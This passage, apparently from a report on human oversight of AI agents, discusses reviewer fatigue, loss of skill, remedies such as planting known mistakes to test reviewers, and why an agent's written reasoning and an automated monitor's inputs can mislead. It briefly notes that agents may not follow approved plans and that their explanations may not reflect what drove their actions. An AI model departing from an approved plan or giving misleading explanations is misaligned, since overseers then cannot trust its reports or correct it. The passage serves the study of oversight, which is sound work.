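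The second part concerns skill. Someone who lets an agent do the work has fewer occasions to look for evidence or practise the task herself. Over time she may lose the ability to tell a good result from a bad one, and a newcomer may never learn to. The argument extends Bainbridge's 1983 point about operators who must check the automation that replaced them. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Approving a plan does not ensure that the agent follows it, which also qualifies the encouraging figures on plans.

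Poor oversight could also make later agents worse. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour smooth summaries over accurate ones.

Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, because testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, but it doesn't show that anyone permanently lost a skill. Much of the research on skill that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns chatbots, essay writing or older kinds of automation. They present the training loop as a possibility, and call for studies of how people's ability to oversee agents changes in different workplaces. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes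 actions that the person has to authorise while it works. That difference is real, but people could still adapt to agents.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Remedy | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's proposal |
| Choosing which decisions people see | She reviews a record change and its payment together, after software has checked the account number |
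| Monitoring the oversight | The office plants known mistakes among the requests and counts how many she catches |
| Training and practice | She handles some claims without the agent every week |
| Workload | She takes breaks and rotates to other tasks |
| Job design | She has the right expertise and no target for the number of approvals |

Evidence for some of these is mixed. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, doctors who gave their own answer first were no more accurate overall. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance.

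### The case for fewer approvals

An opinion piece in the Norwegian technology publication Digi.no argues that, because people are poor checkers, organisations should instead set an agent's limits and stopping rules in advance and involve people only at critical, irreversible points. IMDA likewise says that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale.

The arithmetic and Anthropic's experiment both support this view. A reviewer who is asked to approve 980 harmless actions is less likely to read the 20 requests that matter. A *Financial Times* column, reprinted in *The Straits Times* as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, adds that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of control, which is close to Green's complaint about false security.

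Mitchell and colleagues agree that people's attention should be reserved for decisions that need judgement, but fewer approvals also mean less practice. A reviewer who sees only 20 finished proposals a day may forget how to read an edit history, and then she can't judge the proposals either. Airlines have faced this problem for longer and, according to the column, encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time. The benefits office could use the hours it saves on approvals for similar practice.

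A reasonable arrangement for this office would combine fixed limits on files and payments with one human approval per case, covering both the record change and the payment. Reviewers would also handle some claims without help. An automated check could screen the other actions, provided someone other than its supplier tested it on the office's own work.

### An agent's written reasoning

Many agents write a running text about the task, called a chain of thought, before they act. A reviewer might read it to find out why the agent proposed a payment. For claim 4471, it could include the sentence, "The edit history shows a spelling correction, so the address count should be two."

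The sentence may be true without explaining the action. A language model produces both the reasoning and the action, but nothing guarantees that the action depended on the reasons in the text. The task's wording, which suggested that the office had made a mistake, might have been enough to produce the same proposal. IMDA, citing research by Anthropic, warns that such reasoning is not like human reasoning and may not faithfully explain what an agent did. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point.

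The office could test the explanation by removing the edit history and running the task again, without letting the agent change anything. If the agent still proposed a count of two, the history was probably not necessary for its proposal. The office would have to repeat the test several times, because an agent can act differently on identical information.

The agent's written reasoning is still useful to the reviewer as a lead. If it mentions the wrong claimant, she has good grounds to stop the agent, and if it mentions an edit history, she can open that history. But sensible reasoning isn't evidence that the agent read the right file. She can check that only in the log.

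Anthropic gives its automated check only the user's messages and the agent's actions, leaving out the agent's explanations. The check did worse in tests when engineers included those explanations and the results of the agent's tools. A human reviewer needs more context, but the agent's explanations could mislead her too. The amount and account number on her screen should come directly from the payment program, because the agent's description of a payment could be wrong in the same way as the payment itself.
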